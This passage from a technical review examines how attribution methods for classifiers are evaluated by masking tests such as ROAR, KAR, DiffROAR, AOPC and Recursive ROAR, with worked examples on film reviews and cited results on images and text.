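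Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues reach the same conclusion for heart recordings and other signals in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022). They write that networks of the same design tend to learn similar things only when their training data come from the same distribution, and that masking changes the distribution. Supporters of retraining rely on the same tendency, and both sides cite a 2020 paper by Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall. The two sides disagree about whether the similarity survives masking. In the film-review example it doesn't, because the masks remove what the first model had learned to use.

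Opinion on retraining remains divided. In their 2026 survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey count it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift. That control is an advantage, but it doesn't answer the objection. A data-centric test may be enough for a biologist who wants to know which DNA letters carry information about protein binding, but an engineer checking whether a deployed classifier has learned a shortcut needs to know about that classifier.

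### Does the authors' reply hold?

Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the inputs were uninformative to the model and the attribution's low score is justified, or the same information was present elsewhere in the input. In the second case, they expect accuracy to fall sharply further along the curve, once all the copies are gone.

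If the original model had ignored the masked positions, a retrained model could in principle match its accuracy using the rest. A large drop in accuracy after retraining is therefore good evidence that the original model used at least some of the masked positions. But this doesn't show that the attribution identified the positions the model used, because almost any large set of positions will include some of them.

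*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) demonstrates this on photographs of birds with two random rankings, neither of which depends on a model. One removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle. With 90% of the picture removed, retrained accuracy was 62.0% for the scattered pixels and 5.3% for the rectangle. ROAR is usually read as showing that an attribution is better when retrained accuracy is lower, and by that reading the random rectangle is an excellent attribution.

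They also prove the point with a two-feature example in which the label equals the first feature and the second is noise. When half of the input is removed, a ranking that always puts the first feature on top gets a perfect score for every model, including one that relies on the second feature. A ranking that follows each model faithfully scores worse.

Real attributions benefit from the same effect. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps without using the model or the picture, so the blurring could not add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already found that smoothing its own maps made them score as well as the best methods in its test.

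This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, tend to remove whole objects where other methods remove scattered pixels. It may also explain VarGrad's poor result under KAR, since a compact tenth of a photograph can show less of the scene than a tenth spread evenly over it. Song and colleagues tested only images and warn that the bias may take a different form in text. A similar effect seems likely in time series, because a model can estimate a missing reading from its neighbours, but not if they are missing too.

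The second case fails for the film-review classifier. Its faithful attribution ranks the rating at the top and the unused words at the bottom, so the sharp fall that Hooker and colleagues look for would come only at the end, when the unused words are masked. The attribution therefore still does badly on the test when more fractions are tried.

Even the artificial dataset is less clear than it looks. With enough data, the weights that least squares gives the 16 features are proportional to

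$$a - c\,d, \qquad c = \frac{a\cdot d}{d\cdot d + 0.01}$$

For the twelve uninformative features, $a$ is zero, but the weight is $-c$ times the feature's entry in $d$, which is almost never zero. The model uses these features to estimate the disturbance $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four, where it is typically about ten times as large as the signal. Masking them spoils the subtraction, so the early fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected the original model's reliance on them. The retrained model's accuracy does not fall early because it learns to cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. The inverted ranking is the worst possible one with respect to the data, but not with respect to the original model. It is still a poor description of that model, which usually gives the informative features larger weights.

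Hooker and colleagues concede that ROAR is unsuitable for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a decision stump, which bases its prediction on a single feature. For those models, the researcher would have to compute new attributions after each retraining. They believed that deep networks were exempt because all features can contribute to a prediction. Cai and colleagues disagree because machine learning theory does not guarantee that a trained network uses every informative feature in proportion to its value. As with the film-review classifier, a network that can read every word may still rely on only one.

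### Comparing the top with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, proposed a test called DiffROAR that compares the two ends of the ranking. Their starting point is the predictive power of a masking rule $A$, which is the best accuracy that any model $f$ with architecture $M$ can reach on inputs masked by that rule:

$$\text{PredPower}_M(A) = \sup_{f \in M} \Pr\big[f(x^{A(x)}) = y\big]$$

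Here $x^{A(x)}$ is the input with only the positions chosen by $A$ left visible. In practice, the accuracy of a retrained model serves as the estimate. DiffROAR is the difference between keeping the top fraction $k$ and keeping the bottom fraction $k$:

$$\text{DiffROAR}_M(k) = \text{PredPower}_M(\text{top } k) - \text{PredPower}_M(\text{bottom } k)$$

A positive value means that highly ranked positions predict the label better than low-ranked ones, and a negative value means the reverse. A random ranking scores zero on average.

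The first term is the KAR accuracy at keep fraction $k$, and the second is the ROAR accuracy after removing everything above the bottom $k$. DiffROAR can therefore be calculated from the table of Hooker and colleagues' results. On Birdsnap at 10%, integrated gradients scores 62.6 − 60.3 = 2.3 points, compared with −0.9 for random and 45.8 for VarGrad. ROAR alone put integrated gradients 22 points behind random, and KAR alone put it 25 points ahead. Its DiffROAR score is small because the top and bottom tenths of its ranking are almost equally useful to a new model, and both are far more useful than a random tenth.

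Shah and colleagues applied the test to plain gradients, ranked by magnitude, on four image datasets. For simple networks, the result was positive on one dataset and close to random on another. For the deeper ResNets, it was negative whenever less than about 40% of the pixels remained, so the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the label better than those with the largest. For networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input designed to cause errors, the result was positive on all four datasets at every fraction of pixels below 100%.

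On CIFAR-10, replacing masked inputs with random noise gave the same results as replacing them with zeros. Retraining did matter, because without it the simple networks passed the test whether or not they had been trained against attacks, while the ordinary ResNets still failed.

DiffROAR is still open to the objection that the retrained model is different from the original. Shah and colleagues say the major limitation of both tests is their assumption that the retrained models learn the same features as the original. They also point out that neither test can distinguish good rankings from bad ones when every feature is positive in one class and negative in the other, because all the features are then equally informative.

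To check their conclusion without retraining, they built pictures in which the evidence is known. One half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which decides the class, and the other half shows a meaningless pattern. The digit appears at the top or the bottom at random. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the meaningless half changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

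Shah and colleagues conclude that an ordinary network's gradient highlights the places where evidence *could* appear, as well as the place where it does appear in the given example. This supports their finding that gradients can mislead, though it doesn't show that DiffROAR's result was correct for each real network. The experiment is also relevant to text and DNA, where the deciding word or motif can appear almost anywhere.

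### Changing less of the model

Cai and colleagues try to save computation and change the model less by fine-tuning it. They start from the weights of the model being explained and train it briefly on masked examples. In the most restricted version, they adjust only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the test depends more on what the original model had learned to detect. Fine-tuning with 10% of the examples and 10% of the passes through the data is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

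On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pixels kept, full retraining gave an accuracy of 63.3% for a random ranking and 83.9% for integrated gradients. Fine-tuning only the final layer gave 19.1% and 31.6%. The order of the methods was the same, but the much lower accuracies suggest that the frozen layers still process masked images poorly. Fine-tuning therefore brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove, but it tests a model closer to the original.

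## How is a sweep of masking levels reduced to one number?

A test at five masking levels produces five accuracies for every attribution method, so a comparison of eight methods produces forty. Researchers usually summarise each method's accuracy curve by the area under it, the AUC. (Elsewhere in machine learning, AUC normally means the area under a ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true positives against its false positives. That is a different quantity, although some papers on masking tests call their curves ROC curves too.)

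Let $q_0 < q_1 < \dots < q_n$ be the keep fractions and $a_0, \dots, a_n$ the accuracies at those fractions. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas below the lines:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{q_n - q_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - q_{i-1})\,\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i}{2}$$

Dividing the area under the curve by the width of the range of masking levels gives the average accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1. The same calculation works for a class probability or for a log-likelihood, as in a variant called iAUC.

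A higher AUC is better when the test keeps the top-ranked positions (insertion and KAR), and a lower AUC is better when it removes them (deletion and ROAR).

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs KAR on a task with two equally common classes and gets these accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| Keep fraction | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
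| Method B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

For method A, the four trapezoids are 0.1 × 0.65, 0.15 × 0.81, 0.25 × 0.83 and 0.5 × 0.87, which add up to 0.829. Method B gets 0.8345, so B wins. Other reasonable summaries of the same table disagree:

| Summary | A | B | Random | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC over all fractions | 0.829 | 0.8345 | 0.733 | B |
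| Plain average of the five points | 0.772 | 0.752 | 0.672 | A |
| AUC up to a keep fraction of 0.25 | 0.746 | 0.658 | 0.572 | A |
| Share of the possible gain over random | 0.575 | 0.608 | 0 | B |

The last row takes 0.90, the accuracy on complete inputs, as the ceiling. For A it is (0.829 − 0.733) / (0.90 − 0.733).

The summaries rank A and B differently because the curves cross at a keep fraction of about 0.22. A is much better at finding a few decisive positions, and B is slightly better at finding the best quarter or half. A is the better method for a doctor who will look only at the top tenth of a heart recording, regardless of the full area.

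The spacing of the points also affects the result. The plain average gives each of the five points a weight of 0.2. The trapezoid rule gives a point more weight the further it is from its neighbours, so A's lead of 20 points at 0.1 gets a weight of 0.125, while B's lead of 6 points at 0.5 gets 0.375. More than half of the area between the curves where B is above A lies between 0.5 and 1, where the researcher measured nothing. The straight line between those two points puts A at 0.87 when 75% of the positions are visible. If a measurement there gave 0.90 for both methods, A's area would rise to 0.8365 and A would win.

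Curves cross in real tests too. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) removed pixels from images and found that the curve for integrated gradients fell by far the most steeply at first but flattened later. *ICE* (2026) tested rankings of German words with the language model GPT-2. The gradient had a higher win rate than attention with 10% of the words selected (54.5% against 47.2%) but a lower one with 50% selected (42.0% against 66.6%).

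DeYoung and colleagues take a plain average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, which gives the three smallest selections 60% of the weight. The trapezoid rule over the same range would give them 29%. Emphasising the top of the ranking is reasonable, but it favours methods like A.

### The area over the curve and the area between two curves

Samek and colleagues measured the area above the deletion curve instead of the area below it. Their area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop from the original output:

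$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ masking steps, and the final score is the mean over all inputs. The term for $k=0$ is always zero, so many later papers start at $k=1$ and divide by $L$. A larger AOPC is better when the test masks the highest-ranked positions first, and a smaller AOPC is better when it masks the lowest-ranked positions first.

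If the masking steps are evenly spaced, AOPC and the area under the deletion curve add up to roughly $f(x)$. They therefore rank methods in the same order on a given model, so either can be used.

The degradation score compares the two masking orders. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, define it as

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{lowest first}} - p_i^{\text{highest first}}\big)$$

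where $p_i$ is the probability of the class after masking $i$ time steps. It is the area between the two curves and runs from −1 to 1. Masking can damage a prediction wherever the masks fall, and the subtraction removes the damage that both orders share. A random ranking scores about zero. The calculation is the same as for DiffROAR, averaged over all fractions and without the retraining.

The ten-token film review from earlier, "The plot drags, but the acting is superb.", gives these values:

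| Measure | Better | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the deletion curve | lower | 0.3225 |
| Area under the insertion curve | higher | 0.9265 |
| AOPC, highest first | higher | 0.635 |
| AOPC, lowest first | lower | 0.031 |
| Degradation score | higher | 0.604 |

The lowest-first curve is the insertion curve read backwards, so the degradation score equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, but only if insertion and deletion use the same replacement value, which they do not in RISE. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the difference between the insertion and deletion areas to measure faithfulness for images.

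Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area can also give the same score to rankings with different strengths. An insertion area of 0.93 and a deletion area of 0.33 give 0.60, and so do areas of 0.70 and 0.10. The first ranking is better at finding sufficient evidence and the second is better at finding necessary evidence, so papers should report both areas.

### The chance floor

An AUC of 0.829 is less impressive than it sounds, because random ranking already reaches 0.733 in the worked example and no method is likely to exceed 0.90. The useful range is therefore only 0.167 wide.

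Class imbalance narrows the range in which the curves can lie. If 90% of heart recordings are normal, a model given only masks can predict "normal" every time and be right 90% of the time. If accuracy on complete recordings is 96%, every curve lies between about 0.90 and 0.96, and an excellent ranking scores barely better than a random one. Madsen and colleagues reduce this problem on four text datasets by using macro-F1, which scores each class separately and weights them equally. Always predicting the most common class scores between 33% and 45% on those datasets.

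They also propose a summary that takes the floor into account, the relative area between curves (RACU). For a removal test that runs from no masking to full masking, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{method}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{random}} - b}$$

where $b$ is the performance on fully masked inputs. The numerator is the gap between the method and random ranking. The denominator is the largest gap possible, which a method would reach if performance fell to the floor at once. Zero means no better than random, and a negative value means worse. The last row of the worked example is the same calculation for a keeping test, with a ceiling in place of the floor.

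The area between curves depends partly on the step size, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as invariant. All curves start at the same point, so even a perfect method loses some area in the first step. In the worked example, a method that reached 0.90 with the first 10% of positions would have an area and a relative gain of 0.88, and no method could do better without a smaller first step.

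The ratio also becomes unstable when random ranking is already close to the floor. In the sentence-pair task, where the second sentence stays visible, one network scores 78% on complete inputs and still scores 67% when the first sentence is fully masked. All the curves lie within those 11 percentage points, so a small change in any of them can change the ratio a lot.

Without retraining, the fully masked value isn't a real lower limit either, and the film review's deletion curve dips below it. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) rescales each heart recording so that the complete input scores 1 and the fully masked one scores 0, then measures the area between the two masking orders. The same rescaling would give the film review a score of 1.10, which is higher than a perfect score should be on that scale.

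An average over examples can hide a failure on one class. Baer and colleagues give the example of a method with a degradation score of 1 on one class and 0 on the other. The mean is 0.5 if the classes are equally common and 0.9 if nine in ten examples come from the first class. They propose subtracting a penalty of half the difference between the two class scores, which lowers 0.5 to 0. Reporting each class's score separately is simpler and loses less information.

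### Comparing different models

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that equally faithful attributions can get different scores on different models. In one example, two linear models each take four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In both cases the weights are the correct attribution. Masking the inputs from the largest weight down lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average to an AOPC of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.90. The second score is higher only because that model relies on fewer inputs.

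Interactions between inputs have an even larger effect. The possible AOPC values run from 0.325 to 0.6 for a model built from "or" conditions, where either of two inputs is enough, and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the same model with "and" conditions. The worst ranking for the second model therefore scores higher than the best ranking for the first.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could get on the given input, and placing the actual score between them:

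$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both correct attributions for the linear models then score 1. Trying every order is possible only for very short texts, because ten tokens already have more than 3.6 million orders. For longer texts, beam search builds an order one token at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. The search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

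Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and five datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 is close to the best possible on the first and poor on the second. Normalising often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but hardly changed the order of methods within a model. For comprehensiveness on news articles, the rank correlation between scores before and after normalising was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. The extra computation is therefore usually unnecessary for comparing methods on one model, but the eleven published studies they found that compare AOPC across models needed it.

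One weakness of NAOPC is that a random ranking averages 0.5 on both linear models rather than zero. Another is that its upper limit comes from a search for the masked inputs that lower the output most, and some of those drops may come from distribution shift. An attribution that correctly describes the model on ordinary text may then be unable to reach that limit.

Text length similarly complicates comparisons between datasets. Edin and colleagues suspect that models use only a few words of a long text, so most masking steps change nothing. If three words carry all the evidence, they make up 30% of a ten-word sentence but only 1% of a 300-word review. The deletion curve for a good ranking then falls much earlier on the review, even if the ranking is equally good on both texts.

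### How certain is the difference?

B beats A by 0.0055 in the worked example. Suppose a method's area has a standard deviation of 0.01 across retrainings with different random seeds. With five seeds for each method, the standard error of the difference is $0.01 \times \sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.0063$. This is larger than B's lead, so the researcher should call the result a tie.

Madsen and colleagues give 95% intervals over five seeds, and some are wide. For input times gradient on one set of medical records, the RACU interval runs from −14% to 31.5%. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over three seeds for each image network. For one network, it replaced a seed that had produced a failed starting point, and it discloses the replacement. Undisclosed replacements would make the results look more stable than they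 are.

Varying the seed captures only the randomness of training. A different set of test examples would also give a different curve, and because all the points on a curve come from the same examples, their errors tend to rise and fall together. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that treating several altered versions of one example as independent makes intervals too narrow. It recommends the bootstrap, which draws examples at random with replacement, keeps all the altered versions of each example together, recomputes the statistic, and repeats. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two methods, the researcher should compute the difference between their areas in each draw, since both are tested on the same easy and hard examples.

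Even when the difference in averages is certain, the method with the better average may well do worse on the input a user wants explained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) ranked attribution methods separately for each image and measured how well the rankings agreed. On the statistic it used, 1 is perfect agreement and values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The highest value was 0.48.

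### Only the order counts

Walker, Simon and colleagues object in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that masking tests ignore the size of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Adding 0.35 to every score in the film review would make the explanation badly wrong, because "drags" would change from strong negative evidence to a neutral word and "the" would get a score of 0.35.

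Walker and colleagues' alternative also plots the share of total attribution held by the restored positions. It subtracts the area between this curve and the model's output curve from the ordinary insertion area. On a picture of a warplane, the ordinary insertion area was 0.992 for a variant of integrated gradients and 0.975 for guided backpropagation. The penalty lowered these scores to 0.809 and 0.908, reversing the ranking. Walker and colleagues consider the new ranking correct because guided backpropagation's map is less noisy, but a less noisy map isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

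The penalty also assumes that the output rises in proportion to the attribution. If either "great" or "liked" is enough to make a review positive, a fair attribution gives each word half the credit, but restoring either word alone brings back the whole prediction. The new measure would therefore penalise the fair attribution.

### What to report beside the number

The most useful addition to the single number is the full curve, plotted with the random curve and with intervals. Madsen and colleagues note that some of their removal curves rise as more tokens are removed, a warning sign that a single number would have hidden. A reader also needs the results on complete and fully masked inputs, the fractions tested, the rule for combining the results, and whether higher or lower is better.

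The settings of the test belong there too, because they can decide which method wins. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on handwritten digits, where a lower area was better. The gradient won when they replaced pixels with random noise (20.23, against 25.19 for LRP), but LRP won when they blurred the pixels instead (19.31, against 22.96 for the gradient). On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win by choosing among common settings.

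These areas are far above 1, apparently because each masking step counts as one unit of width. If so, halving the number of steps would roughly halve the area even if the curve's shape stayed the same, which may explain part of the improvement reported for single methods. Dividing the area by the curve's total width avoids this dependence on the number of steps.

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a favourable setting, but the result still depends on which methods and settings the researcher includes. The number of runs also grows quickly, and few researchers could complete them all if each one required retraining. Researchers can still fix the fractions, the replacement value and the summary before seeing any results, and publish the accuracy at every fraction so that others can compute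 a different summary.

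## Why can a sound attribution score no better than random after retraining?

On photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking once researchers had retrained the network. Masking by even a roughly correct ranking should remove more of the evidence the original model relied on than masking at random. But a retrained model can also use evidence that the original model ignored or that counted against the original prediction, and a ranking that describes the original model correctly may leave both kinds visible.

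### The same evidence in two places

Suppose a classifier of reviews like "The movie is great. I really liked it." has learned to use only "great". A faithful attribution gives "liked" a score near zero. But once ROAR masks "great", the retrained model can use "liked" instead, because the information is redundant, meaning that more than one position carries it.

How much the redundancy matters depends on where "liked" ends up in the ranking. Take a dataset with two equally common classes in which every review has eight words, two of which each reveal the label. A retrained model is always right if at least one of the two is visible, and right half the time otherwise. Its accuracy in per cent would be:

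| Words masked | Random ranking | Faithful, "liked" anywhere among the rest | Faithful, "liked" last | Scores recomputed after each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 92.9 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 100 | 50 |
| 7 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 100 | 50 |

If the seven words after "great" all score about zero, "liked" can fall anywhere among them, and the faithful ranking still beats the random one. If the model instead relies slightly on every word except "liked", then "liked" ranks last, and the ranking does far worse than random even though it is just as faithful.

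Extra copies shrink the advantage in the milder case. If a long review contains five clues and the model uses only one, masking half of the words hides all five about 3% of the time with a random ranking and 6% with the faithful one. The resulting accuracies are 98.4% and 96.9%, and variation between training runs could easily hide that gap. Redundancy can therefore explain why a good attribution scores about the same as random. A score well below random requires something that pushes the remaining evidence towards the bottom of the ranking.

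One response is to require that attributions score copies equally. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures how far the scores of two features differ as the features become more alike, and counts a difference as unreliability. According to the paper, SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley-based methods, may give unequal scores even to perfect copies. Equal scores would help in ROAR because both words would be masked early, but they would misdescribe the classifier that uses only "great".

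### Recomputing the scores after each round

Recomputing the attributions after every retraining deals with redundancy more directly. Hooker and colleagues advised this only for models such as decision stumps, and wrote that their results showed it to be unnecessary for deep networks. But they had no recomputed version to compare against, so their results could hardly show that.

Madsen and colleagues ran the recomputed version on text and called it Recursive ROAR:

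1. Train a model on the original texts and score the tokens in every training and test example.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each example.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test set.
4. Use the *new* model to score the tokens that are still visible, and mask the highest-ranked until 20% are masked in total.
5. Continue in this way until every token is masked.

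In the film review, the second model uses "liked", so a faithful attribution of that model ranks "liked" first, and the next round masks it. Accuracy falls to 50% after two words are masked, as in the last column of the table. The procedure also helps with the earlier classifier that used only the "8/10" at the end of a review. The first round masks the rating, the second model uses words like "superb" instead, and the next round masks those.

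Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model on each of eight text datasets, with five random seeds. The datasets included film reviews, sentence pairs, hospital records and bAbI, a set of artificial stories with questions. Their average text lengths ranged from 16 to about 2,270 tokens. One model was an LSTM, a recurrent network, which read the text in both directions and had an attention layer on top. The other was RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT.

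They summarised each curve by RACU, where 0% means no better than random and 100% means that performance falls immediately to the fully masked level. The table gives some of their scores. The last four also appear in a later paper, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, which compares them with a new test.

| Dataset | Model | Attribution | RACU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
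| SNLI (sentence pairs) | LSTM | Integrated gradients | −13.9 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | RoBERTa | Integrated gradients | 56.7 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | LSTM | Attention | 66.5 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | LSTM | Integrated gradients | 11.4 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | RoBERTa | Gradient | 26.1 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | RoBERTa | Integrated gradients | 32.9 |
| bAbI-2 (artificial stories) | RoBERTa | Gradient | 57.8 |
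| bAbI-2 (artificial stories) | RoBERTa | Integrated gradients | 42.0 |

Most of these scores are well above zero, so methods that did worse than random on photographs can do well on text. But no method does best on every dataset. Integrated gradients scores higher than the plain gradient on film-review sentences but lower on the artificial stories. On the hospital records, attention does far better than integrated gradients, even though it did worse in the ERASER removal test. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the task and the model, so a method's good result on one classifier is little reason to trust it on another.

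The LSTM's score of −13.9 on SNLI reflects a small difference in accuracy. Its curves all lie within a range of 11 percentage points, so the score amounts to an average deficit of less than 1.6 points. RoBERTa's score of 56.7 is harder to explain by the scale.

Recursive ROAR takes more computation than plain ROAR. Plain ROAR computes one set of scores per method and can then train the models for all masking levels in parallel. Recursive ROAR computes new scores for the whole training set at each level, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes. With steps of 10%, it computes about ten times as many attributions for each training seed.

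Recursion also means that, from the second round on, the attribution scores describe models that nobody intends to use. If integrated gradients does well, it has worked on a series of related models trained on text with more and more tokens masked. This tests the method on a given task and architecture more than it tests the explanations for one deployed classifier. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later criticised retraining on these grounds. They also object that it leaks the correct label, because the choice of masked tokens can reveal the class. Recursion doesn't prevent this leakage, and it creates a new opportunity for it at every round.

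### Evidence against the prediction

The other explanation is that the scores are signed. In "The plot drags, but the acting is superb.", a signed ranking puts "drags" last because it counts against the label "positive". When ROAR masks the top 90% of the ten tokens, only "drags" is left. In a negative review, the attribution for "negative" ranks praise last, so the praise survives. A new model trained on such data can learn that "drags" means a positive review and "superb" means a negative one, and it could still be highly accurate.

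The original model can't do this, because it has already learned what the words mean. When only "drags" is left, it lowers the probability of "positive", which makes the ranking look better in a deletion test. Signed scores can therefore hurt an attribution when the model is retrained, even though they help it when the model stays fixed. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar measured the benefit with a fixed model on film-review sentences, using a model that had learned to accept masks and was not retrained during the test. Integrated gradients had a RACU of 105.6% with signed scores and 45.3% with magnitudes. The first figure can exceed 100% because masking only the supporting words pushes the model towards the wrong label.

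Cai and colleagues call the retrained version of this effect the Sign issue and blame it for the poor results on photographs. They illustrate it with handwritten digits. When they masked the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest in a 7, the remaining pixels formed a shape like a 1. Masking a 9 the same way left something like a 4. A network trained from scratch can use the 1-like shape to identify 7s if it appears consistently.

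They formalise the argument with mutual information, $I(S;y)$, the number of bits by which knowing a set of features $S$ reduces uncertainty about whether an example belongs to class $y$. Let $S_1$ be the main evidence for $y$. They call $S_2$ secondary evidence for $y$ if it says something about $y$ but more about another class, $y^*$:

$$I(S_1;y) > I(S_2;y) \gg 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(S_2;y^*) > I(S_2;y)$$

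Their theorem states that masking the highest-scoring features makes $S_2$ more informative about $y$ than it was before:

$$\tilde I(S_2;y) > I(S_2;y)$$

where the tilde marks the masked data. The reason is that the attribution treats $S_2$ differently in the two classes. In examples of $y^*$ it scores highly and disappears. In examples of $y$ it scores below zero and stays.

Suppose a classifier sorts posts into ten equally common topics, and the word "engine" appears in 10% of all posts: 2% are car posts that contain it and 8% are motorcycle posts that contain it. A post with "engine" in it has a 20% chance of being about cars, compared with 10% for posts in general, so the word carries only 0.007 bits about whether the topic is cars. ROAR then masks "engine" in the motorcycle posts, where it is strong supporting evidence, and leaves it in the car posts. Every post that still shows the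 word is now about cars, so the word carries 0.069 bits, over nine times as much. The maximum possible is 0.469 bits, which would identify every car post.

The theorem does not apply to an ordinary positive/negative classifier. With only two classes, knowing whether an example belongs to $y$ is the same as knowing whether it belongs to $y^*$, so the two amounts of information are always equal and the condition $I(S_2;y^*) > I(S_2;y)$ can never hold. The theorem's conclusion can also fail in this case. Suppose positive reviews containing a word make up 10% of all reviews, and negative reviews containing it make up 30%. Masking the word in the negative reviews lowers its information about the label from 0.124 to 0.108 bits. If the shares are instead 25% and 35%, masking raises the information from 0.030 to 0.311 bits.

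The proof also assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class. Cai and colleagues justify this by saying that the feature occurs in more than one class, but a word that appears in a fifth of the posts on each of two topics is rarer than either topic. Even in the "engine" example, the word is only as common as each topic. The definition also requires a value far above zero, and 0.007 bits is hardly far above it.

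These gaps weaken the theorem more than the argument, because ROAR can mislead even when the information doesn't increase. In the case where it fell, 87% of it remained after masking, although its meaning was reversed. A retrained sentiment model can use that information whether or not the inequality holds. For the two-class case, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work by Lundberg and others, who described a similar problem as information swapping.

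A word can even get a negative attribution score while supporting the predicted class. Classifiers usually turn their raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Suppose that, without "engine", the raw scores are 3 for cars and 0 for motorcycles and boats, so the probability of cars is 0.91. Adding the word raises the score for cars by 0.5 and the score for motorcycles by 2, and the probability of cars falls to 0.80. The word's attribution is then positive for the raw score of cars but negative for the probability. Cai and colleagues call such features weak positive contributors. Both attributions are correct for the output they explain, but they can rank words differently and so get different results under ROAR.

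Hooker and colleagues already tested the sign explanation in their 2019 benchmark by squaring the scores of their three basic methods, which is equivalent to ranking by magnitude. All three methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. Guided backpropagation gained the most, improving by 8.4 points with 90% of the pixels removed. This supports the view that signs caused the worse-than-random results. But signs cannot be the whole explanation, because a small lead over random is still a poor score for methods that are supposed to find the evidence. Redundancy and the scattered placement of the masked pixels may account for some of the remaining weakness.

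The signs of the attributions probably don't explain the low scores on text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar list the Recursive ROAR scores for integrated gradients and input times gradient alongside their own magnitude-based results, which suggests that the earlier Recursive ROAR experiments also ranked by magnitude.

### Magnitudes, keeping and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues' simplest remedy, written |ROAR|, is to rank words by the magnitude of their scores before removing any. "Drags" is then removed soon after "superb", and the new model can't learn from it. Redundant words remain a problem because a word that the original model ignores also has a low magnitude, so it is still removed late.

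Cai and colleagues' preferred remedy is to keep the top-ranked positions instead of removing them (KAR, which they abbreviate to KEAR). If the kept tenth of a review contains "great", the new model can predict the label from it, even without "liked". KEAR also removes strongly negative words, because they are at the bottom of the ranking. Cai and colleagues argue that this is also a fairer test. To do well on ROAR, an attribution must find *all* the evidence in the data, including evidence the model never learned to use, whereas on KEAR it only has to find useful evidence.

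They compared the tests on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both everyday objects). The table gives the percentage accuracies after full retraining, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top 90% removed | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, top 10% kept | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
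| CIFAR-10, top 90% removed | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, top 10% kept | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
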